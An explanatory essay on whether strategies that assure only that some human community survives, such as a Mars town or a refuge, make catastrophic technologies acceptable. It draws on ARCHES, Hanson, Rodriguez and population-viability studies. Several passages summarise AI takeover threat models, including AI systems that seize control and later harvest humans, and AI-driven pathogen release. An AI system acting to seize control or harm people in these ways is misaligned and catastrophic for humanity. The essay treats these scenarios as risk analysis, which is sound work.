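# Is it enough that some people survive? Evaluating strategies for catastrophic technological risk

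## The claim and the terms it needs

Some technologies could kill a large part of humanity if they failed or if someone misused them. Nuclear weapons are the oldest example, and engineered pathogens and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are newer ones. Most plans for handling such technologies are meant to prevent the catastrophe. A few are some-survivors strategies, which offer no assurance except that at least one human community will survive.

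A settlement off Earth is a familiar example. Suppose a government goes ahead with a technology that might kill everyone on Earth, but first pays for a town of three thousand people on Mars so that some people would survive. Is their survival enough to justify going ahead?

A refuge is a place that people prepare in advance so that a group can outlast a global catastrophe. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) points out that a station that depends on regular deliveries from Earth can do good science without being a refuge. Distance protects the town only against particular dangers, and only if the town has its own reserves and can replace what wears out without outside help. The paper rates a settlement by a conditional probability, the chance that life there continues given that the population of Earth has died. While a town is under construction, that chance depends on when the disaster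 happens, since a half-built town may save nobody.

Sceptics can argue more generally that strategies like this, whether they rely on Mars, bunkers or islands, are predictably too risky, because staying alive depends on too many physical and social conditions at once.

### A floor is not a forecast

"At least some people will survive" sets a floor, or minimum, for the outcome. It is true whether only one village survives or nobody dies. A forecast states what will probably happen, for instance that most people will die and a few won't. The two are easy to confuse because people rarely promise that somebody will survive unless they expect many others to die. The town on Mars provides only a floor. Its existence doesn't indicate how likely the disaster on Earth is, and if the technology turns out to be harmless, the town will have been an expensive insurance policy.

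*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* considers what share of people would die if AI systems seized control, and argues that raising the expected share from 25% to 90% should probably not change much about what anyone does now. Both figures are forecasts, not promises. An article in Scientific American forecasts, more hopefully, that humanity would most likely escape extinction even if an AI fired all of the world's 12,000-plus nuclear warheads, because people are too numerous and too spread out. Such a forecast becomes part of a some-survivors strategy when someone argues that a dangerous project can proceed because people are hard to wipe out.

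Calling a strategy "predictably" too risky means that an evaluator can tell beforehand, from its general features, that the chance of extinction is higher than anyone should accept. Extinction need not be certain, and survival may still be likely. A 5% chance of extinction could be far too high, even though the community would survive in 19 cases out of 20. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes the same distinction between a low estimated chance of survival, which expresses uncertainty, and extinction, which is an event.

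Schell (1982) deliberately closed this gap in *The fate of the Earth*, a book about nuclear war. He held that the possibility of extinction and the certainty of it differ scientifically but are the same morally. In lines reproduced in Wikipedia's article on the book, he grants that it would misrepresent the evidence either to call extinction certain or to rule it out.

### The argument in steps

Set out in full, the sceptics' argument runs as follows.

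1. A surviving community (the people left alive after a catastrophe, whatever their number) needs many conditions to hold at the same time. It needs air, water, food and a bearable climate, and enough cooperation among its members to keep all of these going.
2. Each condition can fail, and one failure may be enough to kill the community.
3. The catastrophe has already removed much of the margin that protected people before it: stores, trade, medicine, other communities that could send help.
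4. The highest probability of extinction that anyone should accept is very low.
5. So a strategy that assures only the survival of some community is too risky.

The material on conditions comes from *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020). Critch and Krueger list what human bodies require and observe that each route to disaster may be improbable even though the chance of at least one happening is much higher. Their "human fragility argument" builds on this. It holds that most possible states of the Earth would kill all humans, so an unstoppable change that nobody had made safe for humans probably would too. They are writing about AI that transforms the planet in ways nobody can stop, and don't discuss plans that promise only that some people will survive. They also leave open how much care would be enough to keep the species alive.

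Nuclear war is the best-known example of the lost margin. According to *Long-Term Biological Consequences of Nuclear War* (1983), survivors would face hunger, freezing temperatures, darkness and near-lethal doses of radiation, and regions that were not bombed would also suffer because the world's economies depend on one another. The paper concludes that human extinction "cannot be excluded", which is a much weaker claim than saying it is likely.

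Schell defends the strict limit on acceptable risk. Once extinction is possible, he wrote, "we have no right to gamble", because the stake is in human terms infinite and a fraction of infinity is still infinity. This conclusion is stricter than the sceptics need, and probably stricter than they want. If every non-zero chance of extinction is infinitely bad, then a one-in-a-billion chance is as unacceptable as one in two, and almost every policy fails, including doing nothing. The sceptics need only a low but finite limit. They also need to resist the excuse that humanity already faces larger dangers. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* asks why one risk, however high, should justify taking another that is easy to avoid, but admits that many thoughtful people find the excuse reasonable.

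None of these works puts the five steps together, so the full argument is a reconstruction from their parts. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes ways in which AI could lead to the killing of "all or almost all" humans, and one of its stories includes a strategy for saving only some people. In that story, governments and robotics companies are at war. When a government attacks one of the companies, another releases lethal pathogens worldwide, having kept a vaccine to protect its own employees and to use as a bargaining chip. The bargaining fails, and most of humanity dies within months. The paper does not cover what happens to the vaccinated employees afterward or draw a general conclusion about plans to save a few people. It sorts catastrophes by who, if anyone, intended to kill.

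### What is left to object to if the guarantee is real

The argument contains a puzzle. If the promise is kept, at least one community will be alive at every moment of some period, so extinction within that period is impossible. Its probability is zero, which is below every limit, however strict. The premises about fragile conditions also become irrelevant, since a true guarantee means that somebody or something has kept enough of those conditions in place.

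One way out is to doubt the guarantee. In practice a guarantee is somebody's argument that a community will live, and arguments contain mistakes. An evaluator who is 99% confident that the argument is sound has to allow for an extinction risk of up to 1%. The real figure may well be lower, because a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion and because the catastrophe may never come. Sienicki and Sienicki separate these possibilities with a formula for existential outcomes in general. Applied to extinction alone, it becomes:

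P(extinction) = P(catastrophe) × P(extinction, given the catastrophe) + P(extinction without the catastrophe)

If the catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening and the survivors then have a 10% chance of dying out, the first term is 1%. The premises about needs, failures and lost margin concern only the survivors' chance of dying out, not the chance of the catastrophe. Anyone who calls every some-survivors strategy too risky therefore also has to address how likely the catastrophe is, or limit the claim to cases where it is a serious prospect.

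The other way out is to object to the deaths. A plan under which billions die is terrible even if the species survives, and a person can say so without any theory of what survivors need. The Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear War, Nuclear Winter, and Human Extinction* comes close to this position. It argues that nobody can win the debate over whether any humans would live through a nuclear war, and that nobody needs to have it, given what such a war would do to most people. This may well be the better objection, but it differs from the first in that it doesn't depend on any limit on extinction risk. It does depend on a forecast of how many people would die, because a plan that only sets a floor on the number of survivors might still end with everyone alive.

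### What can happen to the survivors

"Some survive" covers a wide range of futures. Seven outcomes are worth telling apart.

| Outcome | What happens | Does the promise of some survivors hold? | Extinction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All survive | The catastrophe never comes, or it kills nobody | Yes | No |
| Most survive | Many die, but societies continue | Yes | No |
| A community survives and recovers | Most people die; the survivors regain a large population and a technically capable society | Yes | No |
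| A community survives without recovering | Most people die; the survivors stay few or poor | Yes | No |
| Survivors live under another's power | People remain alive but no longer decide their own future | Yes | No |
| A community dies out later | Survivors outlast the catastrophe and fail after years or centuries | At first | Yes |
| Immediate extinction | Nobody outlasts the catastrophe | No | Yes |

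Partial survival means any outcome in which most people die but the species survives. People differ widely on the moral question of how bad each of these outcomes is compared with the others and with extinction.

The rows can overlap, and one can lead to another. In a second story from Critch and Tsimerman, two AI systems take over much of the world and win the war that follows. The survivors live pleasant, well-entertained lives under the systems' rule. The systems then build an economy that doesn't need humans, and harvest the living world, including people, for materials. An evaluator who assessed the survivors' lives before that point would have recorded a success.

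A less deliberate version appears in *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?*, an explainer from AISafety.info. Remote populations might escape an attack because they pose no threat, then die from the waste heat or mining of an expanding industry. The explainer also reports the opposing view, common among participants in a forecasting exercise called the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, that killing nearly everyone is extraordinarily hard and people in harsh, distant places would survive. Extinction can also happen slowly, without an attack. *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* gives a 44% probability to a scenario in which machines gradually take over enough industries to run an economy without people, and the last humans die between 2040 and 2050.

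A community can die out even if its environment isn't deadly. Critch and Krueger point out that humanity could disappear from a habitat that remained livable throughout, by failing at every stage to use its power to save itself.

Extinction, in the strict biological sense that Sienicki and Sienicki adopt, means that no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. A catastrophe that kills billions but leaves survivors is not extinction in this sense, even if the only survivors are a handful of people who can no longer have children and their extinction may be only a matter of time. The tournament instead counted any outcome with fewer than 5,000 survivors as extinction. By that rule, the Martian town of three thousand is extinct on the day Earth dies, even if all its inhabitants are healthy. The threshold presumably reflects a belief that so small a group would not last. That belief may be correct,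 but it is a forecast. An evaluation of the town should find out whether it would last, and this definition decides that in advance.

Recovery is similarly easy to misjudge. Survivors who have rebuilt nothing after a century might still rebuild later. Sienicki and Sienicki ask for separate evidence before anyone calls a collapse permanent. They add that a society can recover without restoring today's institutions or machines.

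### For how long?

A promise that a community "will survive" is incomplete without a time period. Suppose a community has a constant one-in-a-thousand risk of dying out each year. The same community then has about a 90% chance of lasting a century, a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years, and a less than one-in-20,000 chance of lasting ten thousand years.

A constant yearly risk is a simplification. The risk may be highest in the early years and fall as survivors learn to farm the new climate, or it may start low and rise when the stored medicine runs out. Either pattern makes the choice of period matter more. A plan could look excellent over five years, while the stores last, but hopeless over fifty.

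Making the period endless doesn't help, because nearly every course of action eventually ends in extinction, even the cautious one of never building the technology. Comparing the options then becomes pointless. An evaluator can instead apply one fixed period to every option and state what supplies each may count on. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* calls for both steps when comparing settlements with other protective measures.

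### Extinction and existential risk

Writers on these subjects use the term "existential risk" in different ways. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who largely introduced the term, uses it broadly. Lucas Perry, who hosts the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, paraphrases Bostrom's definition as any risk that would permanently and drastically curtail the potential of intelligent life originating on Earth. This would include extinction, a future of endless suffering, or one in which humanity gets permanently stuck in a bad political system.

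Critch told Perry that he prefers to keep the term for extinction alone. He thinks Bostrom's broader category deserves a name, but that people argue much more about which disasters are as bad as extinction than about what extinction is. He also thinks people who want to prevent a permanent dictatorship should be able to work together without first agreeing on whether it would be worse than extinction, so he calls such dangers "societal scale risk". He adds that computer scientists have little patience with vague terms, and that whether humans still exist is about as clear as a criterion can be. Even this criterion has hard cases, such as people who have copied their minds into computers.

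Evaluators who agree on all the facts can still reach opposite verdicts on a some-survivors strategy if they define existential risk differently. A plan might be certain to leave ten thousand people alive for as long as the Earth is habitable, but also certain to keep them from ever recovering. That plan would carry no existential risk in Critch's sense but guarantee an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's. Using the word "extinction" avoids this confusion, provided that the assessment separately covers failure to recover and life under another's power.

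### Probability, expected value and decision rules

A probability is a number from 0 to 1 (or 0% to 100%) that expresses how likely an event is, given the available evidence. An expected value is the average value of a choice's possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability. A decision rule ranks options by their possible outcomes and, in some cases, the probabilities of those outcomes.

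Critch gives an example that shows why the rule matters. Some people would accept a 1% chance of dying in order to double their lifespan, and others would refuse. Suppose a woman of 40 would otherwise live to 80. Refusing leaves her 40 more years. Accepting gives her a 99% chance of 120 more years and a 1% chance of none, an expected value of almost 119 years. She should accept if her rule is to maximise expected years, but she can refuse without miscalculating if her rule is never to run a 1% risk of death for something she doesn't need.

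The same thing happens with whole populations. Suppose that eight billion people face a choice between two policies. Under the first, there is a 50% chance that everyone on Earth dies, but the town on Mars is certain to survive. Under the second, there is no town, and there is a 1% chance that everyone dies and a 99% chance that nobody does. The expected number of deaths is about four billion under the first policy and 80 million under the second, so a rule that minimises expected deaths selects the second. A rule that rejects any extinction risk above one in 10,000 selects the first, since its extinction risk is zero. If the town instead has a 5% chance of dying out after the disaster, the first policy's extinction risk rises to 2.5%, and it is then worse than the second on both extinction risk and expected deaths.

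## Listing the conditions that survivors depend on

The easiest way to list the conditions is to work backwards from a living person. The list starts with the things that person would die without, then adds what supplies each of them and what keeps the supply going, until it reaches things that need no upkeep. For air, the list for a fishing village ends with the atmosphere, which nobody has to maintain, while the list for the town on Mars includes pumps, electricity, spare parts and the few people who know how to mend a pump.

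Each entry also needs an amount and a time limit. People die within minutes without oxygen, within days without water, and usually within weeks without food. Listing only "water" is not much use, because nobody can check whether a community has enough without knowing how much it needs, how clean the water must be and how long the supply must last.

### What a human body needs

Critch and Krueger first list what the human body needs to survive: oxygen in the air, liquid water, air and water free of poisons, tolerable radiation, suitable air pressure and temperature, and digestible food. A large enough change in any of these would be deadly.

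Food differs from the other conditions because it comes from other living things, which have needs of their own. A lifeless planet could have the right temperature or pressure by chance, but it would have no food. Wheat needs soil, rain and a long enough season without frost. A change in the weather may therefore kill a person by killing the wheat, even if that person could easily live through the weather itself with a coat and a stove.

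Critch and Krueger note that machines already work under the ocean, in space and on Mars, whereas people can visit those places only while machines keep the conditions around them safe. This matters to their argument because an economy run by machines could push the air or the climate far outside human limits and keep working.

### The human fragility argument, step by step

Critch and Krueger's argument concerns what they call "prepotent" AI, meaning AI that no group of people could stop and that would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, including through farming and industry. Such changes might be harmless at first, but many kinds of change, if they keep accumulating, eventually push some condition the human body depends on outside the range it can survive. This could happen in many ways, and although each is unlikely, Critch and Krueger expect that a system nobody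 has made safe would eventually cause one of them.

Even if each route to disaster is unlikely, the chance that at least one occurs can be much higher. Suppose there are 50 independent routes, each with a 1% chance. The chance that none happens is 0.99^50, or about 60%, which leaves about a 40% chance of at least one. If the 50 routes are really the same event described in 50 ways, the chance stays at 1%. And if each route has a one-in-a-million chance, the total is at most 50 in a million, which is much higher than one in a million but still tiny. Critch and Krueger give neither the number of routes nor a probability for any of them, so this part of their argument can't establish by itself that disaster is likely.

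They support this with a comparison to planets. They write that an AI system "arbitrarily generated" from all the possible prepotent ones would most likely be deadly, just as an arbitrarily generated planet would be. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Critch adds that raising the level of almost any chemical element on Earth would kill people, and he describes the futures in which people live as a narrow keyhole.

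The comparison with a randomly chosen planet shows well how particular human needs are, but it is a poorer guide to what a technology would do to the Earth. The Earth starts with oceans and a breathable atmosphere, and removing them would take a powerful process or a long time. The word "unstoppable" is therefore important in the definition, because a change that nobody can stop may continue for long enough to remove them.

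Critch makes the same point using an image from his interviewer, Lucas Perry, who compared the Earth's chemistry to a set of knobs. People don't set the knobs perfectly, Critch says, but they can gradually correct one that starts to go wrong. His example is climate change, which he thinks humanity could still stop if everyone agreed to. Critch and Krueger's report describes a correction that people have already made. In 1973 scientists discovered that CFCs, a family of industrial chemicals, damage the ozone layer, and by 1987 governments had signed the Montreal Protocol to ban their production. If people lose control of the knobs, they can no longer make such corrections.

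Survivors of a catastrophe could lose control of the conditions they depend on even without an unstoppable machine. A few hundred people in a valley have no satellites to measure the ozone layer and no influence over a burning coal seam or a leaking chemical plant a thousand kilometres away. However, so few people would do little harm to the planet themselves, and if the disaster is a single event, such as a war or a plague, conditions may drift back towards their earlier state without help. The human fragility argument therefore applies most strongly to survivors when whatever caused the catastrophe is still changing the planet afterwards.

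### What a community needs

People mostly meet their bodily needs together, and a list of those needs doesn't explain how. In *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, the economist Robin Hanson (2007) divides what a society depends on into four kinds of capital, by which he means anything that helps people produce more. Natural capital is soil, ores, trees and water. Physical capital is cleared fields, ditches, buildings and tools. Human capital is health, skills and known techniques. Social capital is the ways people have found to coordinate, from sharing household chores to running courts and governments.

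For a small surviving community, these four kinds come down to something like the following.

| Condition | What happens without it | What might stand in for it |
|---|---|---|
| Skills | Good tools and land lie idle; minor injuries and difficult births kill | Teaching by anyone who knows; books, for people who can already do most of the job |
| Tools | Every task takes more hands and more food | Salvage; cruder tools that people make on the spot |
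| Seed and livestock | There is no next harvest and no herd | Wild plants, game and fish; gifts or purchases from neighbours |
| Division of labour | Nobody has time to become good at medicine or metalwork | Fewer and broader trades |
| Trade | A shortage of salt, metal or medicine becomes permanent | Stores; local substitutes; going without |
| Trust | People hide food and stop lending, sharing or planning together | Family ties; rules with somebody to enforce them |
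| Internal peace | Fighting kills workers and destroys stores | Splitting into groups that live apart |
| Care of children | The community grows old and dies out | Relatives and neighbours who share the work |

The last row is easy to overlook because if a community stops raising children successfully, its adults may not notice any shortage for twenty years.

The rows also need to be checked together because, as Hanson points out, the value of almost any piece of capital depends on what else is nearby. A fence that is useful on a prairie is useless in a jungle, and a nuclear engineer's skills may be worth millions in a rich country but nothing in a poor one. A warehouse of tractor parts is likewise worth little to people without tractors.

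Hanson also considers social capital crucial. Places with plenty of it can recover quickly from wars that devastate their fields, buildings and population, while places with little can stay poor even after outsiders send money and training. This suggests that an evaluator should ask how a community settles disputes before asking how much food it has stored. But Hanson's examples are whole countries and regions that can trade with their neighbours, so it is harder to say whether social capital would also matter more than supplies for two hundred people cut off from everyone else.

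### How a loss deepens a disaster

Hanson compares the danger to tripping on a staircase. One slip hardly matters by itself, but it may cause another, and the person may end up at the bottom with a broken neck. He uses "social collapse" to mean a drop in a society's output that is out of proportion to the disturbance that caused it. Modern production needs a constant supply of electricity, water, food, heat, transport, communication, medicine, defence, training and sewage disposal, and he argues that a long failure of any one of these can destroy the whole system. Older societies could also collapse. A century of reduced rain, including three droughts, apparently drove the Maya from their cities, despite their great experience with drought and irrigation.

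Part of the damage comes from how people behave once they expect the worst. In ordinary times, most people keep their promises because others will remember if they don't. In a severe crisis, people care less about the future and more about immediate gain. Hanson's example is a judge who would normally never take a bribe but takes one when his life is at stake. Thieves then expect to go free, and people stop making or growing things that could be stolen. Savers may stop trusting banks, or even paper money.

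A crisis also changes what things are worth. After a hurricane, whoever owns petrol, timber or fresh water is suddenly rich, and neighbours who think the gain undeserved may feel entitled to take these supplies. Leaders who fear a panic have a reason to play down the damage. People know this, so they stop believing their leaders even when they are telling the truth, and each household acts on its own guesses.

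The evidence on how many people would die in this way is thin. Hanson presents a chart, based on the record of deaths in war, in which only one in fifty of those who live through an extreme disaster survive the collapse that follows. That ratio depends on the chart's line for direct deaths, which he calls speculative. He also notes that, across several kinds of disaster, deaths seem to grow faster than the size of the physical event, but adds that collapse may not be the reason. The mechanisms are more convincing than the one-in-fifty figure. None of them requires unusual people or an unusual disaster, and all of them get worse as the expected loss grows.

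### Two meanings of "overlapping"

People who call the conditions of survival overlapping may mean either of two things, and the difference can reverse the verdict on a community.

The conditions that survivors depend on may also depend on one another. Electricity drives the pumps that supply water, and many power stations need water for cooling, so a failure of either can stop both. An article on the website Resilience describes how such "systemic" risks spread to other systems, and gives water, energy and food as an example of systems that form a network. When conditions are linked in this way, each one added to the list is another place where a failure can start.

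They may also mean that the conditions can substitute for one another, in which case a longer list improves the survivors' chances. A village with a river, a well and a rain barrel can lose any two of them and still have water.

Counting entries is therefore pointless until the evaluator has separated needs from ways of meeting them. Food is a need, and wheat, potatoes, fish and goats are ways of meeting it. A community is fragile if it has only one way of meeting a need, or if all the ways share a weakness. For example, a drought may empty the river, the well and the barrel in the same summer. This is a common-cause failure, in which one event destroys several safeguards. A catastrophe large enough to threaten the species is the kind of event that could cause one.

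A chain from fuel to public order illustrates both meanings. Suppose a farming town of 4,000 people grows exactly enough grain for itself, using diesel tractors and bought fertiliser. Factories make most nitrogen fertiliser from natural gas, so a collapse of fuel supplies could deprive the town of both. Suppose also that each field yields half as much without fertiliser, and that people can work only two-thirds of the fields without tractors. Losing fertiliser alone would leave food for 2,000 people, and losing tractors alone would leave enough for about 2,700. Losing both would leave a third of the harvest, enough for about 1,300.

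The damage to the fields then changes how people behave. Families hide grain, and able-bodied adults leave the fields to stand guard. Farmers plant only what they think they can protect. Some people eat the seed grain to avoid starving, which makes the next year's harvest even smaller. By then, a new delivery of diesel might not be enough, because the town has also lost seed and trust.

Substitutes can remove several of these dependencies. Beans, clover and manure add nitrogen to the soil. Horses can pull ploughs, though they eat part of the harvest, and nobody can breed and train a team in one season. Above all, the town needs time to change over, which a year's grain stored in a dry barn would provide.

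The cause of the catastrophe also affects how badly survivors need the deliveries that have stopped. If a plague kills nine in ten people in a community of 4,000 but leaves everything else intact, the 400 survivors inherit all the fuel tanks, tools and grain, and can limit their farming to the best tenth of the land. They may hardly notice the missing deliveries for a year or two. Survivors of a nuclear war that also burns the stores and darkens the sky would not have these advantages.

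### Nobody picks a state of the Earth at random

The most common objection to the human fragility argument is that it assumes future states of the Earth are picked at random. *counting arguments and ai* criticises similar reasoning in biology, where someone counts all the possible arrangements of a protein, finds that hardly any of them work, and concludes that a working one could never come about by chance. The count may be correct, but the conclusion wrongly assumes that proteins are picked at random from the whole set, when evolution builds on arrangements that already work. Technology doesn't change the Earth at random either, because engineers build it for people who need breathable air, and a product that poisons its users usually stops selling long before it changes the atmosphere.

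Critch and Krueger anticipate much of this. Their conclusion covers only a system that people deploy "absent any effort to render it safe to humanity", and they agree that more and better coordinated effort would lower the risk. In their terms, the chance of survival depends on which systems people are likely to build, and that depends on how much care people take. Their argument is therefore about what happens by default, and it doesn't apply directly to a technology that thousands of people have worked to keep within safe limits.

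Critch and Krueger cite two bodies of research that suggest different answers to how much care would be enough. Charles Perrow's book *Normal Accidents* (1984) implies that people should expect catastrophic failures in any system that is both complex and tightly coupled, meaning that trouble in one part quickly spreads to the next. Research on highly reliable organisations suggests instead that well-managed hazardous systems can run for decades without an incident. Critch and Krueger ask whether anybody could keep up such a record indefinitely, and leave the question open. They write that without a "rigorous theory of global human safety", it is difficult to tell how dangerous a given system is or how much danger further work would remove.

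Without a theory of which conditions survivors depend on, a developer can't show that a technology will leave those conditions intact. But a sceptic who says that a some-survivors strategy is *predictably* too risky is also making a prediction without such a theory. Its absence justifies caution, and a demand that anyone who offers assurance should supply the evidence, but not a confident forecast that the survivors will die.

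Rohin Shah, who writes the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of AI safety research, doubts the argument for a more practical reason. He takes Critch's worry to be that many powerful systems, without good coordination, would move the world in a "random" direction. Shah is less persuaded than Critch because he thinks governments, regulators and security services would already be working to prevent such outcomes, especially any that could plausibly cause extinction. In the comments, Critch's co-author questions whether institutions can keep up with rapid technological progress. Shah replies that American institutions succeed in providing water, roads and electricity and in avoiding nuclear war. He accepts that climate change is some evidence against his view, and that his optimism assumes no huge, sudden jump in capability.

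Many people can also steer carefully and still end up, collectively, where none of them wanted to go. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* tells several stories in which humanity dies out as a result of AI, although no single person or machine is the cause. The stories aren't evidence of how often such things happen, but they show that random choice isn't the only way to miss a narrow target.

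Shah's point is limited when applied to a surviving community, for a reason unrelated to AI. Regulators and security services make a catastrophe less likely, but a catastrophe also destroys them, so they can do little for the people who come out of the shelter.

### People have lasted this long

In setting out the case for resilience, *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* observes that humanity has survived every disaster so far. People live in deserts, rainforests and the Arctic, so an optimist may say that humans can tolerate a wide range of conditions.

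People can survive in some of this range because of their equipment and knowledge more than their bodies. An unclothed person would soon die in an Arctic winter, and people live there because they know how to make warm clothing and find food under ice. This supports the optimist in one way, since people can take knowledge to new places. But it also moves several entries from the physical list to the social one, because the necessary knowledge can be lost when the people who have it die.

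The long record is also weaker evidence than it looks. Alexey Turchin and two anonymous co-authors attribute this to survival bias, because people can look back only on a history in which the conditions for their existence held. The record would contain no total failure whether those conditions were sturdy or humanity had been lucky. They argue that dangerous climate tipping points may therefore be closer than the past suggests, so fairly small human actions could set off runaway warming. They don't think the bias changes the outlook for purely natural disasters very much, and they still expect the Earth to stay habitable for at least millions of years.

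Critch and Krueger reason that because nature has changed little in ten thousand years and hasn't wiped out humanity in that time, it probably won't in the next hundred years. They don't extend this reasoning to engineered pathogens or AI, which are too new to have a track record.

Dispersal is a better reason for hope than the record, because it works even against new dangers, provided that they don't reach everywhere equally. Hanson compares two assumptions about who dies in a disaster. If only the disaster's strength matters, events tend to leave either a great many people alive or nobody, and preparing a few survivors is nearly pointless. If people differ widely in how well they can resist, because of distance, stored wealth, health or military strength, it takes a far stronger event to kill the last of them. In his worked example, the yearly chance of extinction is about one in a thousand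 on the first assumption and about one in 500,000 on the second. Neither figure is a measurement, because he extrapolated the figures for large events from a pattern in smaller ones. An evaluator needs to know what kind of disaster is coming before treating scattered villages as separate chances of survival, because distance helps much less against a change in the whole atmosphere than against a local famine.

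### Foragers and the shorter list

Hunter-gatherers can live without most of the conditions in the table above. They don't depend on banks or a power grid, they make their tools from nearby materials, and each person can do most of the group's work. They still need skills, peace within the group and care for their children. Humans lived like this for most of their history, so the fertiliser chain and others like it are necessary for the survival of farming towns and cities, but not of the species.

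This is a serious objection to the social conditions on the list, but a weaker one to the physical conditions. Foragers depend directly on wild plants and animals and usually keep small stores, so a summer without sunlight could starve them sooner than a town with a full granary. Hanson hopes that a small connected group could take up hunting and gathering, but on the condition that the environment is healthy enough. Survivors from a ruined city would also lack a forager's training, even though they have the same kind of body.

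Hanson argues that a refuge must withstand the disaster and, if desperate people outside might loot it, must also be remote, well defended or secret. Its stores should above all help the inhabitants return to at least a hunter-gatherer life, because modern machines would soon break down and most books would describe things that a tiny population couldn't do. He thinks a hundred people can't support an industrial society and perhaps not even a farming one, so they would have to forage until there were enough of them to farm, and farm until there were enough to return to industry. On a cosmic scale, he considers it unimportant whether this takes a thousand years or a hundred thousand.

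He therefore suggests filling refuges with real hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers, along with the tools they already use, and perhaps rotating them in from a protected region where they practice their skills. They would need the discipline to wait inside until it was safe to leave. This approach would not work for the town on Mars, where there is nothing to hunt or gather. Its inhabitants have to keep an industrial society running from the first day, with however many people they have.

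Hanson notes that nobody can judge promises about large disasters by track record, because such disasters are so rare. The police may say they would keep order through a social collapse, but they have never had to. He proposes trials instead, in which people live in isolation near a refuge for long periods while others observe how well they return to a simple, self-sustaining life. These trials could reveal a missing tool or a forgotten skill. They would reveal less about trust, since the volunteers would know that the outside world still existed and that people there would remember how they had behaved.

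## Estimating the chance that survivors last

Until someone runs the kind of trials Hanson proposes, evaluators have to estimate a surviving community's chances from indirect evidence. Researchers have studied how people might feed themselves after a collapse, simulated small populations, and examined what happened to groups that lost contact with everyone else. This evidence helps estimate one factor in the formula for extinction risk, the chance that the survivors of a catastrophe later die out.

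### How far the population would have to fall

Rodriguez, in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?*, assumes a catastrophe has occurred and considers whether the resulting collapse would kill everyone within about a generation. By collapse she means that effective government and nearly all of the world's industrial food, water, power, transport and communication systems stop working for more than six months. She examines three cases.

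| Share killed at first | Survivors | Other damage | Her judgement of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None to infrastructure or climate | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Major damage to infrastructure; nuclear winter | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Extensive damage to infrastructure; a worse nuclear winter; biological weapons | Fairly unlikely |

In each case, the survivors first live on what the old economy left behind, such as grain stocks, tinned food, tools and fuel. Rodriguez calls this the grace period. With billions of people to feed, the supplies would last between a few months and a year, and she expects people to fight over them until few enough remain to live on what is left. For 800,000 people, even the scarcest supplies would be enough for at least 50 years, so most would spoil before they could be used. While supplies lasted, people who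 had never farmed or fished could learn. Many would already know how, since between one and two billion people are subsistence farmers. Even if only a tenth of the subsistence farmers who survived the first case could carry on farming, more than 50 million people could feed themselves.

Nuclear winter makes this much harder, especially in the Northern Hemisphere. In models of a war between the United States and Russia, temperatures fall by 10 to 30°C there and by 5 to 10°C in the Southern Hemisphere. Rodriguez therefore expects farming to continue in places like Australia and New Zealand. She also expects the cold to last ten years at most.

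Her best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not once the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000, even if the catastrophe does no damage to the climate or infrastructure. The Martian town of three thousand is below this range. But its inhabitants live together and planned to be there, whereas her estimate is for survivors scattered across a planet.

She describes the study as a first step, and it would be a mistake to rely heavily on its numbers. She spent about an hour on each of several questions about the worst case, and says that her estimates of the supplies rest on "particularly poor sources" and ignore spoilage. She chose the turning point by judgement, without deriving it from a model. The study also leaves out second catastrophes and slow declines over centuries. In discussing the worst case, she calls extinction "fairly likely" in one sentence.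 As a commenter noticed, this seems to be a slip, because she calls it fairly unlikely in both the summary and the conclusion.

Comments on Rodriguez's study criticize it as both too pessimistic and too optimistic. One commenter thinks she is too pessimistic about the mildest case, since the survivors would have more land and fuel per person, and notes that the Black Death didn't reduce the amount of food produced per survivor. Another worries that starving people would eat the most useful wild plants and animals to extinction, so the land would feed fewer foragers than it once did. The same commenter points out that if there is too little food for everyone, sharing it equally could cause everyone to starve.

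### How small is too small?

A minimum viable population is the smallest one that is unlikely to die out by chance over a given period. Rodriguez puts it at 100 to 1,000 people with a reasonable balance of the sexes. Other researchers' estimates fall within or above this range, largely because they use different criteria for viability.

In *A Model-Based Analysis of the Minimum Size of Demographically-Viable Hunter-Gatherer Populations*, White (2017) simulated each person in a hunter-gatherer population, with rules for marriage, birth and death. He counted a population as viable if it lasted 400 years, and found that about 150 people were usually enough. Looser marriage rules allowed smaller populations to last because women spent less of their fertile lives without a partner.

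The simulation covers only ordinary luck in who dies, who has children, and whether those children are boys or girls. It leaves out droughts and epidemics. It also protects the population by lowering everyone's risk of death whenever numbers drop below a set size. If that size is 500 and only 400 people remain, each person's risk is a fifth lower than it would be at 500. This could be realistic for a band that now has more game per head, but not for survivors in a poisoned landscape.

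White also describes two older simulations. Wobst used one to estimate that people need a population of 175 to 475 to be sure of finding partners. In the other, by Moore, groups of 4 to 60 people landed in an empty land. At low fertility every group died out, but at high fertility some groups of ten survived the dangerous early years and then grew quickly. Moore concluded that no group is large enough to guarantee success if its fertility is low or its mortality is high, but that every group has some chance.

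*Minimum founding populations for the first peopling of Sahul* (Bradshaw, Ulm and colleagues, 2019) gives a much larger number. Sahul was the landmass that joined Australia, Tasmania and New Guinea when sea levels were lower. The paper estimates that 1,300 to 1,550 founders were needed to keep the chance of falling below 50 people within 100 generations (almost 2,800 years) to about one in ten. Its model includes occasional catastrophes. The founders didn't all have to arrive at once. Groups of about 130, landing every 70 years for seven centuries, did roughly as well.

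Slow growth explains much of the danger. At the model's basic rate of 0.37% a year, a population takes nearly two centuries to double, so a small group stays small for a long time, and a bad decade can come at any point in that period. The results depend heavily on the rates of survival and childbearing. Nobody can measure these for people who lived more than 50,000 years ago, so Bradshaw and colleagues used rates from modern hunter-gatherers.

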